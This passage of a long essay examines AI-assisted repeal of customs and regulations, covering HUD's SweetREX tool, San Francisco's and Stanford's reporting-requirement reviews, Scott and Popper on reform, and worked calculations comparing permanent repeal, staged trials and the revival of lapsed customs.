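An AI can also make the opposite mistake and supply a purpose for a custom that has none. A model that can argue for a planted answer in trigonometry can presumably argue for keeping a well closed, and well-written stories about resting the water or sparing the herds are easy to produce. With the figures used earlier, the AI names a purpose for 180 useful customs and 70 idle ones, so a custom with a named purpose has a 72 percent chance of being useful. If a more inventive model named a purpose for 240 useful customs and 420 idle ones, that chance would be 36 percent, barely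 above the 30 percent for all the village's customs. Even a useful custom may not serve the purpose the model named.

AI models weaken Chesterton's condition that a reformer must see the use of a fence before removing it. Meeting the condition in 1929 took some effort, and a person who made the effort had probably learned something. A reformer today can ask a model what the closed month was for and get the story of the drovers in ten seconds, including the railway that made the rule obsolete. If the story is invented, he seems to have met the condition but knows no more than before. A defender of the rule can just as quickly get a story in which the danger to the well is as great as ever.

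Requiring an explanation of a custom before abolishing it still works if the gatekeeper asks for one that someone has checked. If the explanation involves drovers, they should appear in the market records. If it is that the well needs a month's rest, the well should refill more slowly without one. The office can also give the model a false version of the rule, such as that the well closes in spring, or that the lower well closes instead of the upper one. If the model explains the false version as smoothly as the true one, its explanation of the true one is worth very little.

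Researchers could measure this habit much more easily than the miss rate, because they would not need new discoveries. They could make up two hundred customs by drawing a place, a season and a prohibition at random, then count how many the model explains. A few random rules might do some good by accident, but most would not.

A model that explains nearly every custom is not necessarily more believable when it finds no purpose. The inventive model, which misses only 20 percent of useful customs, finds no purpose in 60 useful customs and 280 idle ones. A custom it judges to have no purpose therefore has a 17.6 percent chance of being useful, slightly worse than the 16 percent for the model that missed twice as many useful customs.

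## AI-assisted repeal across whole bodies of rules

The district office asked an AI about one rule, but governments in the United States have begun using AI models to search whole codes of law for rules to repeal. The models' quick, confident advice now covers thousands of rules at once.

These programmes deal with written rules, which are an easier case than customs. A federal agency publishes its reasons for a regulation in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and a city council leaves minutes and committee reports. When a model judges such a rule useless, an official can usually look up what it was for, but nobody can do that for the closed month at the well. Any trouble these programmes had with written rules would probably be worse with customs, and success would be only weak evidence that the method is safe for customs.

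### SweetREX and half the federal rulebook

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut federal spending and regulation, built an AI tool for finding rules to delete. Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, relays a Washington Post report that DOGE wanted the tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to delete around 100,000 of them, which it claimed would save $1.5 trillion a year. The work would happen "mostly through the automated tool with some staff feedback", according to the Post excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. A White House spokesman said at the time that the administration had not approved any single plan.

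The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was one of the first agencies to try it. According to the Post's documents, the tool had helped make decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. One HUD employee said that it made several errors, and that in several places it misinterpreted the law and wrongly reported that a regulation's drafters had misunderstood it. That is one person's account, but a lawyer can catch this kind of mistake by reading the statute.

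HUD later had to release records about the tool, named SweetREX after Christopher Sweet, one of its makers. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) includes the instructions for staff. A spreadsheet listed each section of the regulations, with the model's finding on whether a statute required it and a recommendation to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. Under the instructions, the proposed eliminations were "the default case". To keep a section that the model found was not required by statute, staff had to write about three or four sentences, ideally explaining why it was essential to the agency's mission, its legal duties or the integrity of a programme. They needed about one sentence to delete a section that the model would keep.

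Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* traces these instructions to emails from May and June 2025. The group, which obtained the records and opposes the administration's policies, says it only infers that the spreadsheets came from an AI. The inference looks sound, because HUD's records contain the same instructions together with slides about SweetREX.

The slides described staff as "in full control" of which regulations stayed. This was formally true, because agency lawyers had to edit and submit every repeal. But if a reviewer has a hundred sections to check and must write a paragraph to keep one but nothing to let it go, she will probably let some go that she would have defended if asked about them one at a time.

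The model also had to judge costs and benefits on very little evidence, like the one that judged the well from a short letter. HUD's slides list nine criteria for flagging a regulation. Four concern legal authority, such as whether the regulation goes beyond what Congress allowed. Three require policy judgements, such as whether its costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits, or whether it unduly burdens small businesses. A slide on what information the model received mentions only the statutes behind each regulation. Those texts can help with the legal criteria, but they don't show how many tenants a safety rule has protected.

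Outsiders also cannot easily tell how hard the designers pushed the model towards deletion. The slides mention more than 8,000 words of instructions to the model, and HUD withheld the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". WIRED reported in 2026 that HUD had withheld more than a hundred documents, some of them as "deliberative AI input". A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the magazine that the law contains no exemption for AI, since the existing one protects candour between people. Without the prompt, critics can suspect a bias towards deletion but cannot test for it by running the same sections through the model with neutral wording and counting how many recommendations change.

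It is still unclear whether any rule was repealed because of SweetREX. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* quotes a source familiar with the records who could not tell whether HUD had written or rescinded anything on the tool's advice, and notes that HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* still reported that it was unclear whether HUD had ever used it. That is hard to reconcile with the Post's figure of 1,083 sections. Perhaps staff worked through the spreadsheets and the agency then did little with them.

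The government's official totals are far below 100,000. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, counts 646 deregulatory actions, 218 of which changed the Code of Federal Regulations. It doesn't mention AI. The plan for 2026 targets 702 rules, according to Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026). These counts are not strictly comparable with DOGE's, since a single action can delete many sections, but the gap is so wide that most of the original plan has probably not happened.

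The effort has not ended, though. Scott Langmack, who circulated the HUD instructions, now directs AI for deregulation at the Office of Management and Budget, according to the LinkedIn profile that WIRED cites. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. No US law requires the government to disclose that it used AI to write or change a rule, according to WIRED. An agency could therefore repeal a rule on a model's advice and publish reasons that its lawyers wrote afterwards. So the lack of clear evidence does not show that SweetREX had no effect.

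### San Francisco's required reports

San Francisco used AI for a narrower job, listing every law that requires someone in the city government to write a report. In *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) describe STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), a system they built at Stanford University and used with the city attorney's office. The city's code and resolutions run to about 16 million words, and people could previously search them only by crude keywords. STARA divides the law into separate provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references that bear on each one. A language model then reads and classifies each provision. STARA found 528 such laws, more than twice as many as in 2000.

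STARA only found the reporting requirements. The city attorney's office asked departments to identify those they considered obsolete, too complicated or no longer useful, then proposed deleting or merging 36 percent of the requirements that the city could amend. One required the director of public works to report every two years on newspaper racks, the street-corner stands where papers were once sold. Another, 80 years old, required quarterly reports from the Redevelopment Agency, which already had to report much the same things elsewhere. Hardly anyone would want to keep these requirements, and the people who did the work could explain why they were unnecessary.

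Asking the departments had a weakness, however, because the work of writing a report usually falls on different people from those who benefit from reading it. A department can reliably say how many hours a report takes, but it may not know that a women's shelter relies on one of the figures, and it may prefer that nobody read about its failures. In Merton's terms, the departments could speak for only one of the groups that the requirement affected. The village would get a similarly one-sided answer if it asked only the households that carry the water.

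Mission Local (2026) reported that the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, postponed a vote on the proposal on June 30 for two weeks because several supervisors said they could not make sense of all the changes in the 362-page ordinance. The clerk of the board, who seldom comments on legislation, called it a "deviation from the norm". Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand what the ordinance changed.

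During the delay, amendments restored several requirements. The police and the district attorney would still have to share data on domestic violence with the Department on the Status of Women. Reports on sexual harassment and updates on how many small businesses the city's case managers had served also came back. The purposes of these requirements were clear once someone noticed the reports on the list. Their late restoration suggests that the departments' review had missed, or not valued, what the reports did for other people.

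In July the board passed the ordinance by seven votes to four. It also changed the city's audit of its own surveillance technology from every year to every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. An audit that finds nothing year after year can look like wasted effort to its auditors, even if officials use the technology more carefully because they know the audit is coming.

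Melgar agreed with the substance of the changes but voted against the ordinance. She objected that dropping a report is a policy decision and that the process was not sufficient for so many at once. Shamann Walton, who also opposed the ordinance, wanted the board to split it into smaller pieces. AI made it practical to find 528 requirements in 16 million words, but it did not give the eleven supervisors more time to consider each one.

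### Fifty states and New York's order

The same Stanford group then scanned 500 million words of law from all fifty states for reporting requirements, commissions and fees. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026), reporting requirements in California grew by 400 percent between 2000 and 2025. Reading Maryland's reports could take up to fourteen weeks, a week longer than its legislative session. Maryland's agencies named 20 percent of their reports as candidates for deletion or merger. This account comes from the university that built the tool, and it contains little about repeals that went wrong.

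In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered state agencies to carry out a "regulatory reset" by removing outdated requirements, burdensome fees, and obsolete reports and commissions. An official in her office credits the Stanford tool with turning the law into data that agency staff can review. New York still has a provision, for example, requiring the state's Board of Regents to report on action against "subversive" teachers, although the Supreme Court found that measure unconstitutional in 1967.

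The Stanford researchers' evidence about what happens to the reports may be the most useful part of their work for judging unexplained rules. In California, 30 percent of the reports that officials should still be producing may never have been completed. They calculated that one report took 3,500 staff hours and cost more than $870,000 to produce, while others took a few hours and attracted thousands of views. These figures don't depend on whether a model or an official can think of a purpose for a report. Repealing the requirement for a report that nobody has ever written is unlikely to deprive anyone of much.

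View counts can also mislead, because a report with four readers may matter a great deal if one is a judge. But the village could collect similar evidence about its well, such as whether households keep the closed month or quietly draw water at night, and who objects to those who draw it.

### Who had to make the case

Whoever designs a programme like these has to decide what happens to a rule that nobody defends, and that decision affects the outcome at least as much as the quality of the AI does.

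| Stage or proposal | What the AI contributed | If nobody speaks up for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| SweetREX, staff review | Recommended keeping or deleting each section | It goes forward for deletion |
| San Francisco, departments' review | Found the reporting requirements | It stays unless the department picks it out |
| San Francisco, board's vote | Nothing further, apart from one supervisor's use of Claude | It goes if it is on the list |
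| New York's order | Turned the law into data for agencies | It stays until an agency acts |
| Stanford's model statute | Nothing required | It expires on a fixed date |

In San Francisco, while the departments were reviewing their reports, someone had to give a reason for dropping each one. Once a report was on the list, the burden of proof shifted to its defenders, who had to find it among hundreds of pages and persuade the board to take it off. The model statute, which Stanford offers to any state, would openly place the burden on those who want to keep a report. Reporting requirements would expire automatically after a set time unless the legislature renewed them. That seems reasonable for a report whose readers can say why they need it, especially as everyone would know the expiry date in advance.

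If people must explain a custom to keep it, a custom of unknown function will be abolished before anyone has examined it. Suppose the district office sends the village a spreadsheet of forty customs, all marked for abolition, and asks for three or four sentences on why any of them is essential. HUD's staff could answer such a request by looking up a regulation's published reasons. The villagers could explain the harvest supper and the grazing dates, but not the custom concerning the well, because they don't know its function. The customs they could explain would survive, whether or not those customs were useful. Oakeshott and Hayek attributed this test to rationalism.

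Keeping every custom by default would be just as crude, because all forty would stay however heavy some of them were. An office reviewing many customs at once could instead sort them by what they demand of people and how easily the village could bring them back. It could then drop the light ones without much discussion, or leave them alone, and spend its time on the few that are burdensome or risky. Neither SweetREX's spreadsheet nor San Francisco's single vote allowed much of this sorting.

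### What developers tell their models

A government instructs a model through its prompt, but the company that develops the model also tries to shape how it gives advice, and some companies publish what they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a document on the character and conduct of its Claude models. In it, Anthropic describes Claude as a newcomer to the world with an unusual capacity to create and destroy, and asks it to be humble about how much it can see, to respect what it inherits and can't replace, and to take care not to break or remake things casually.

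This comes close to Burke's warning about demolition, though it is addressed to a machine and mainly concerns what Claude itself does. A model that applied the same attitude to its advice would probably tell the office that it could find no purpose for the closed month, list what it had not been able to check, and ask who keeps the rule. The constitution also says Claude should be frank and substantively helpful, and says of society's ways of governing and deciding that the point is not merely to preserve the status quo. Claude therefore isn't told to defend every old practice, and a villager who is tired of carrying water should still get an honest answer.

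OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, applies to the well mainly through its general rules about honesty. It asks models to express uncertainty where it matters to the user's decision, describe significant viewpoints fairly, and not steer people to serve their own agenda. With only a short letter to go on, a model that followed these rules would not say flatly that the closed month does nothing.

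Both documents state aims that training achieves only in part. They also did not apply to most of what SweetREX did, because the tool was "primarily Gemini", Google's family of models, as Sweet told colleagues according to a WIRED passage reprinted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. Even a model trained to respect inherited practice might have done the same work without hesitating, because a request to identify regulations with no basis in statute looks like ordinary legal research. The instructions to staff made deletion the default, and the model's developer had no say in them.

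### Scott's planners and their successors

The American political scientist James Scott asked in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) why so many large schemes to improve people's lives have failed. He begins with German foresters who wanted timber they could count and predict. From the late eighteenth century they cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed old forest with rows of a single species, all the same age. The first planting grew very well. Later ones did much worse, partly because the first had lived on soil that the old forest had built up. The decline took about a century to become clear.

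Scott argues that the most disastrous schemes combined four things. The state had made nature and society "legible", meaning simple enough to record and manage from an office. Its planners were very confident they could redesign life scientifically, an attitude he calls high modernism. The government was willing to use force, and the public was too weak to resist. His examples include Soviet collective farms and the 1970s campaign that moved millions of Tanzanians into planned villages.

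SweetREX clearly had the first two features but mostly lacked the other two. It turned the law into spreadsheet rows and measured its success by the number of words it would eliminate. According to its slides, it would cut the work on each section from 30 hours to 1.2. But a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed repeal, consider comments and defend the result in court, and staff, journalists and a legal group all objected to SweetREX. Those obstacles may help explain why the government's 2026 plan lists 702 rules.

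A bigger difference is that a HUD regulation is itself central planning, written in an office for the whole country. Scott worried that such plans crowd out *metis*, the practical knowledge that people acquire by coping with local conditions. Repealing a regulation might sometimes give tenants and housing managers more room to use that knowledge, so Scott's account works poorly as a general criticism of cutting written rules. He also accepted that states need a legible society for good purposes, such as fighting epidemics. San Francisco's list made the city's duties legible to its residents as well as to its lawyers.

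Scott's account fits the well much better. The office's letter reduces the closed month to one sentence and leaves out the aunt who sends a boy home with an empty bucket. An AI that judges that sentence judges only the part of the custom that an office can see. Scott was not sentimental about old practices, though. He granted that scrubbing clothes on a washboard is an art, and that people who can afford a washing machine gladly give it up. He might well have said the same of the forty hours, provided the people who carry the water made the decision. His cases can't show how often planning fails, because he chose ones where it had.

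In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade update the argument. They argue that machine-learning systems organise much of life by sorting people and things into categories, as a bureaucracy does, while adjusting continually to what people do, as a market does. People could see bureaucratic categories and organise against them, but they often don't know how an algorithm has classified them, so they have no one to complain with. The algorithm's results can also look like what people already wanted.

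Little of this applies to SweetREX, which was a conventional bureaucracy that used AI to read faster. It had written criteria, a form to fill in and named officials, so people knew what to object to once the records came out. Farrell and Fourcade's description fits a situation that no government has planned, in which the villagers ask a chatbot themselves. Suppose that over a few years a thousand villages each hold a meeting, hear the model's answer read out, and vote to open the well. No ministry has ordered anything, and no one has any reason to feel coerced. Every village thinks it has made its own decision, and nobody can notice that all of them followed the same advice.

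### One answer for a thousand villages

If each of those thousand villages drops a custom because an AI with a 40 percent miss rate found no purpose for it, each custom still has a 16 percent chance of being useful, on the figures assumed earlier. On average, 160 villages will lose a useful custom, whether they all consulted one model or each consulted a different one.

The number of advisers changes how far the result is likely to be from 160. If the AI's errors are independent from village to village, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.16 × 0.84), or about 12, and the number of villages that lose something would almost certainly be between 120 and 200. If the errors have a pairwise correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 999ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 259.

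Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all the closed wells work in the same way, so that the custom is useful either everywhere or nowhere, and a 50 percent chance that the wells are independent of one another. Then there is an 8 percent chance (half of 16 percent) that all thousand villages lose something useful, a 42 percent chance that none does, and a 50 percent chance that about 160 do, so the average is still 160.

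The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and using the same model for every custom does not by itself produce it. If the thousand customs were all of different kinds, a model might be wrong about a fasting day for one reason and about a grazing date for another, and the errors would be nearly independent. They would be more strongly correlated if many villages had the same kind of well, or if the model regularly missed one kind of benefit, such as what neighbours learn about each other from a rule. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 12 to about 83. Anthropic's constitution notes that because all copies of a model have the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up.

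Someone who cares only about the expected number of losses has no reason to prefer scattered losses to losses that happen together. Most people would prefer scattered losses because they are easier to repair. A village with a spoiled well can buy water from its neighbours and ask how they manage their wells. If every well in the region has gone bad, there may be nobody to buy from and no elder who remembers how people kept the rule.

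When every village reforms at once, no unreformed villages are left for comparison. Suppose that in a severe drought a tenth of all wells fail whatever people do, and that the well also fails in every village that gave up a useful closure. If all thousand villages have opened their wells, about 244 fail, and officials can easily blame the drought. If only half have opened theirs, about 122 wells fail among those 500 and about 50 among the other 500, a difference officials could hardly overlook.

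So the order in which villages act matters a good deal, especially when errors are strongly correlated. In the simple case above, if twenty villages opened their wells first, either none, about three or all twenty would lose something, and the remaining 980 would have a fair idea of what to expect. If the errors were independent, the first twenty would show only that about one village in six suffers, not which ones. Going in stages helps only if the harm appears quickly. Early results would have misled everyone after Bali's first good harvests or in the early decades of the German forests.

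A gradual pace would help with written rules too. From Poverty to Progress' *What If We Could Use AI To Repeal Half of Government Regulations?* proposes that the government use AI to repeal about 1 percent of existing regulations every month, starting with those whose repeal would bring the greatest economic benefit. Repealing half of them would take more than four years. The author wants speed, but this is far slower than DOGE's timetable, and officials could stop if the first repeals went badly. With 200,000 regulations, the government would still repeal about 2,000 a month, so someone would have to monitor the effects.

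Models can also be uniformly cautious. If every copy advised every village to keep its closed month, about 840 of the thousand would go on carrying water unnecessarily. With fifty households in each, that comes to 1.68 million hours every autumn. No village could learn from its neighbours that its rule was useless, because none of them would have opened a well.

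## Deciding under doubt, with a worked calculation

A village may have to decide whether to keep the closed month at its well before anyone knows what the closure does. It can still compare the burden of the rule with the harm that ending it might do, and consider whether it could undo a mistake. The figures below are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real custom, but they show which of these factors matters most.

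### Why a probably correct verdict can be bad advice

One unit is the forty hours that a household spends carrying water each autumn, so keeping the rule takes 1 unit a year. Suppose that if the closure is useful, dropping it does 10 units of harm a year, perhaps through bad water or lost animals. The village looks 20 years ahead and weighs each year equally. The closure has a 16 percent chance of being useful, as calculated earlier for a custom in which an AI with a 40 percent miss rate finds no purpose.

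Ending the rule for good saves each household 20 units of carrying. There is a 16 percent chance that the closure was useful, in which case ending it also does 200 units of harm, so the expected harm is 32 units. On average, then, each household loses 12 units (20 − 32), or 480 hours of work, even though the AI is probably right that the closure is useless. Out of 100 such villages, 84 gain 20 units per household and 16 lose 180, so the total losses outweigh the gains.

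Permanent removal is worthwhile only if the chance that the closure is useful is below 1 in 10, which is the yearly burden of keeping it divided by the yearly harm of dropping a useful one. That threshold depends on the estimate of harm but not on the time horizon. If dropping a useful closure did 5 units of harm a year, the threshold would be 1 in 5, and following the AI's advice would gain 4 units. An official who accepts the 16 percent chance that the closure is useful still needs an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do, which "the rule does nothing" doesn't provide.

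### Opening the well for one year

The village could instead run a trial removal, dropping a custom for a set time or in some places, with a plan for watching the effects and restoring the custom if needed. Suppose first that the trial is ideal, so that leaving the well open for one autumn always reveals any harm and the village can always close it again.

In the trial year a household saves 1 unit but has an expected loss of 1.6 (16 percent of 10), so it loses 0.6 on average. If the closure turns out to be useless, which has an 84 percent chance, the well stays open and the household saves 19 more units, which adds 15.96 on average. If the closure turns out to be useful, the village restores it and is back where it started. The trial therefore gains 15.36 units on average (15.96 − 0.6), nearly as much as the 16.8 the village would gain if it knew the answer in advance.

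However, restoration may fail because people's habits have changed. If a useful closure cannot be restored, the village loses 9 units a year (10 of harm, less the 1-unit burden of keeping the closure) for the remaining 19 years, or 171 units. Since there is a 16 percent chance that the closure is useful, the trial's expected gain would fall by 27.36 units if restoration were certain to fail. If restoration succeeds with probability r, the expected gain is 15.36 − 27.36(1 − r), which is positive only when r is above about 0.44.

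A trial can also fail to reveal the harm, with the same result for the village. If it reveals the harm 70 percent of the time and restoration then works 60 percent of the time, the village recovers in only 42 percent of the bad cases, and the trial loses about half a unit. False alarms are less serious. If a quarter of harmless trials fell in a bad year and frightened the village into closing a well it could have left open, the gain would drop by about 4 units.

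The AI's accuracy matters much less once a good trial is possible. An ideal trial gains 20 − 29p, where p is the chance that the closure is useful, so it is worth running whenever p is below 69 percent. Even at 47 percent, the highest chance in the earlier table of miss rates, it would gain about 6 units. At that chance, though, a real trial is worthwhile only if restoration succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when p is 16 percent. A more accurate verdict from the AI therefore helps most where a custom would be hard to bring back.

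On the same figures, the moderate defender of custom and the supporter of a trial are close. If two autumns of measurement with the well closed could settle the question, the village would carry water for two more years and then save 18 units in 84 percent of cases, an expected gain of 15.12 units. That is about ten hours of work per household less than the gain from the trial. The two disagree about whether anyone can learn what an open well does by studying a closed one. The village can find out where the salt water lies without opening the well, but probably not how the neighbours will behave.

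### Cases where another choice wins

The next table compares each choice with keeping the rule, in units over 20 years. It assumes a village can always restore a custom once it sees harm.

| Case | End the rule for good | Drop it for one year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| The well: burden 1 a year, harm 10 a year, 16% chance of use | −12 | +15.4 |
| A cruel custom: burden 12 a year, otherwise the same | +208 | +202 |
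| A building line: burden 0.1 a year, a single loss of 5,000, 1% chance of use | −48 | about −48 |
| The well, if nobody can see the harm for five years | −12 | −12 |

The cruel custom does more harm than losing it could, so ending it gains 40 units even if it is certainly useful. The village can therefore decide without knowing what the custom does. Ending it on a trial basis does slightly worse than ending it outright, because the village would bring the custom back if a benefit appeared. Acting on the AI's advice is right in this case, though almost any adviser would have said the same.

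The building line is a row of old stones below which nobody in the village may build. Keeping the rule is a small nuisance. If it is useful, it is because a great flood will come at some point, and a flood that revealed this during a trial without the rule would already have destroyed the houses. The village should drop the rule only if the chance that it is useful is below 1 in 2,500. If that chance starts at 1 percent, an AI's verdict of "no purpose" could bring it that low only if the AI gives the same verdict on fewer than 4 percent of useful customs. The village should therefore keep the rule.

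That reasoning is easy to abuse. Somebody could claim that opening the well has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing a million units of harm, an average loss of 100, and could block any reform with a similar claim. The village should therefore count only disasters for which somebody can point to a checkable cause, such as flood mud under the lower fields, even though this will sometimes exclude a real danger.

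A one-year trial would miss a slow harm, as the mother in Henrich's manioc example did. Burke, in a passage reprinted in *Notes on Karl Popper's "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition"* (2010), warned that "the real effects of moral causes are not always immediate". Suppose the harm begins at once but nobody can see it until the fifth year. A five-year trial would gain 9.6 units if restoring the custom always worked. But people will have changed their habits by then, and if restoration succeeds only 70 percent of the time, the gain falls to 3.1 units.

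Rare harms need permanent monitoring rather than a longer trial. Suppose the closure, if useful, matters only in a drought, which comes one year in ten and does 100 units of harm if the well has been open. A single open autumn will probably be wet and reveal no harm. A village that then stopped monitoring would lose about 9 units on average, while one that kept monitoring and closed the well after the first drought that did harm would gain about 4.

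The strongest case for leaving the decision to the villagers is that the figures differ between households. A family with a donkey might put its burden at 0.2 units a year, and an old couple on foot at 3. Ending the rule for good would then leave the couple 28 units better off over 20 years and the family 28 units worse off. An official could average the figures, but would have to decide how much each household counts. Some villagers may also value the walk itself, and if they value it more than the hours it takes, they should keep the closure even if it certainly does nothing for the water.

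The couple and the family could still agree on a trial. If restoration is certain, the couple gains about 49 units from the trial and the family about 1.8. The family's gain disappears if the chance of restoration falls below 94 percent, so the family could reasonably ask who has promised to close the well again and whether anyone can hold them to it.

### Popper's small adjustments

The argument for trials comes from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers pick a definite evil, change one institution to reduce it, watch the result, and adjust. He opposed utopians who want to rebuild society from a blueprint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he modelled this approach on science, where people propose a theory, look for its errors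 and improve it. When reformers change many things together, as Bali's officials did, nobody can tell which change had which effect.

Popper gave an early form of the argument in a 1940 lecture, which *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints for programmers tempted to throw away old code. He said that people make small social experiments all the time, such as opening a shop, and that if a plan for a single institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult."

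Popper (1962) wrote directly about customs in "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition", a lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*. He gave it partly because he knew of no adequate reply to Oakeshott's recent attack on rationalism, which he thought powerful but largely disagreed with. Popper thought that people can't act rationally without some idea of how others will respond, and that traditions supply the regularity this requires. He suggested that the mere existence of such regularities is perhaps more important than their merits. But traditions also give reformers something to criticise and change. People who start from existing arrangements at least know "where the shoe pinches", whereas the faults of a wholly new society would take a long time to appear.

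Popper also set a condition similar to Chesterton's. He said that before rejecting a tradition on rational grounds, people have to understand in a general way what its function may be. The word "may" makes his condition much easier to meet. The villagers only need to work out what closing the well might plausibly be doing to know what to watch, even if they never discover why it closes.

His two lectures differ on how easily a change can be undone, which matters most to the calculation. In 1940 he assumed that readjustment would be fairly easy, citing examples such as insurance and arbitration courts, which officials set up and can alter. In the later lecture he called some local traditions precious and "very difficult" to restore. He was thinking of scientific research, which died out in ancient Greece and took a very long time to take root again. The closed month falls somewhere between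 an insurance scheme and a research tradition, so Popper's confidence about small reforms doesn't give a value for r.

### Can people bring a lapsed custom back?

On Rarotonga, the main island of the Cook Islands, a ra'ui was a chief's ban on fishing a stretch of lagoon or picking a crop, usually for a season, and was marked with a coconut leaf. *The Reimplementation of the Ra'ui* (Hoffmann 2002) reports that villages once beat, fined or drove out offenders, who also feared supernatural punishment. By the 1970s the system had lapsed, and if an elder put up a leaf to save coconuts for a feast, people tore it off. In February 1998 the island's traditional leaders declared new ra'ui in five parts of the lagoon.

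They had a lot of help. New Zealand's aid programme paid for signs and leaflets, a conservation charity helped with the management plans, and the fisheries ministry surveyed the stocks. At a meeting in 1997, the government, businesses, fishers and chiefs had agreed that the chiefs must declare the ban themselves, because islanders trusted them more than the government. Memories of older customs also helped. One community leader could describe a grandmother tying a leaf to a stick in the water while the rock cod spawned.

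The leaders of the revival acted because they thought over-harvesting was threatening the lagoon, according to the Cook Islands Ministry of Marine Resources' *Ra'ui (Marine Protected Areas)*. Hoffmann found more kinds of coral inside one ra'ui than at a site within 500 metres of it, but one pair of sites can't show whether they already differed before 1998. The villagers at the well can't point to any such purpose. A trial that revealed a harm would give them one, and "the water dropped two metres last October" is probably a better reason to close the well than any they have now.

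A revived custom may also differ from the one that lapsed. On Rarotonga, community wardens now enforce the custom that fear of the supernatural once enforced. *French Polynesians revive traditional rahui to protect fish — and livelihoods* (2024) quotes the anthropologist Tamatoa Bambridge as saying that the equivalent custom there is "no longer sacred and linked to the gods". Nothing is lost if the custom worked by resting the reef, but if it worked because people feared to break it, the new version might not last.

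The Langalanga people of Solomon Islands had closures that did depend on fear. *Livelihoods and Fisheries Governance in a Contemporary Pacific Island Setting* describes how priests sacrificed pigs and put a spell on anyone who entered a closed area. A separate taboo on eating sharks, giant clams and some other species happened to conserve them, so conservation was a latent function in Merton's sense. The study reports that these practices ended when the area became Christian, around the Second World War. People now sell sea cucumbers and shark fins, and mostly ignore the newer Christian taboos because breaking them seems less dangerous.

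People can also keep or revive a custom after losing some of the authority or rules that governed it. In part of southern Madagascar, people still mark out land with the customary cactus hedges, but according to *Patterns of Loss and Regeneration of Tropical Dry Forest in Madagascar*, the elders among the newer inhabitants have no established authority over the land. Settlers clear forest to claim it, and nobody applies the rules that once governed the hedges. *Pan-African review of cultural uses of carnivores* reports that communities across Africa have revived suppressed practices that use wild animals, while some of the controls that limited the killing have gone.

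These cases don't give a success rate, and successful revivals probably attract more writers than failed ones. They suggest that trusted leaders and living memory help. The village's grandparents would still remember the custom after one open autumn, but after twenty years the village would need something like Rarotonga's organisers and money to revive it.

### Opening the wells in turn

A district with many villages need not open all its wells in the same autumn. Suppose it has twenty villages, and the closure is useful either in all of them or in none. If all twenty run the ideal trial at once, their total shortfall from perfect knowledge is 28.8 units (20 × 1.44). If two go first and the rest copy the result a year later, the shortfall is 18, made up of 2.9 for the two trials and 15.1 for the year of possibly needless carrying in the other eighteen villages. If the wells differ between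 villages, the two results are weak evidence about the rest, and the eighteen will have waited for nothing.

The villages still waiting also serve as a comparison group, as long as the district draws lots for the order. If the keenest villages went first, they might also be the ones with the best wells, which could distort the comparison.

Pacific fishing communities already work partly in this way. On Mangaia in the Cook Islands, traditional leaders open closed stretches of reef for a day or a week and then close them again. According to the Cook Islands Ministry of Marine Resources (2018), the island council postponed opening one stretch in March 2018 until the ministry's officers could come and count shellfish before and after the harvest. On the atoll of Tikehau in French Polynesia, fishermen and researchers divided the fishing grounds into zones with temporary restrictions, and ecologists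 survey each zone, according to the UCSB Bren School.

*Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures* reports that short closures of octopus grounds in Madagascar led the communities involved to go further, banning destructive fishing methods and setting up six permanent reserves. It attributes this to people's willingness to organise when they can see that the benefits exceed the burden. These fishers were adding closures, not removing them, but a village that had measured the effect of one rule might likewise be more willing to examine the next.

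A sunset clause, like the automatic expiry in Stanford's model statute, helps when nobody makes a decision. In a trial at the well, the clause should apply to the opening, so that the closure returns the following autumn unless the village votes otherwise. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at the evidence. Many American states adopted general sunset laws for their agencies after Colorado did so in 1976, and several later suspended or repealed them, partly because the reviews took so much work. The village should therefore name in advance the person who will measure the water and the level at which the well closes early.

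### What to ask the AI for

Popper thought that observation needs a theory to guide it, and that just telling a young scientist to go round and observe is bad advice. A village that opens its well and waits to see what happens would be following that advice. It needs a list of functions the closure might serve. An AI is more useful for making this list than for judging the custom, because it can produce the list easily and a wrong item does far less damage than a wrong verdict.

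| What the closed month might do | What should follow if the well stays open | When this would show |
|---|---|---|
| Let the well refill before winter | Lower water in December than in past years with similar rain | In the first dry autumn |
| Keep salt water from rising under the fresh | Saltier water, beginning at the bottom | Perhaps after several years |
| Keep people from drinking while passing herds foul the water | More stomach illness after harvest | Within weeks, if the clinic counts cases |
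| Show villagers who will enforce a rule | Fewer objections when somebody skips road repairs | After years, mostly among newcomers |
| Nothing | No change in any of these | Never with certainty |

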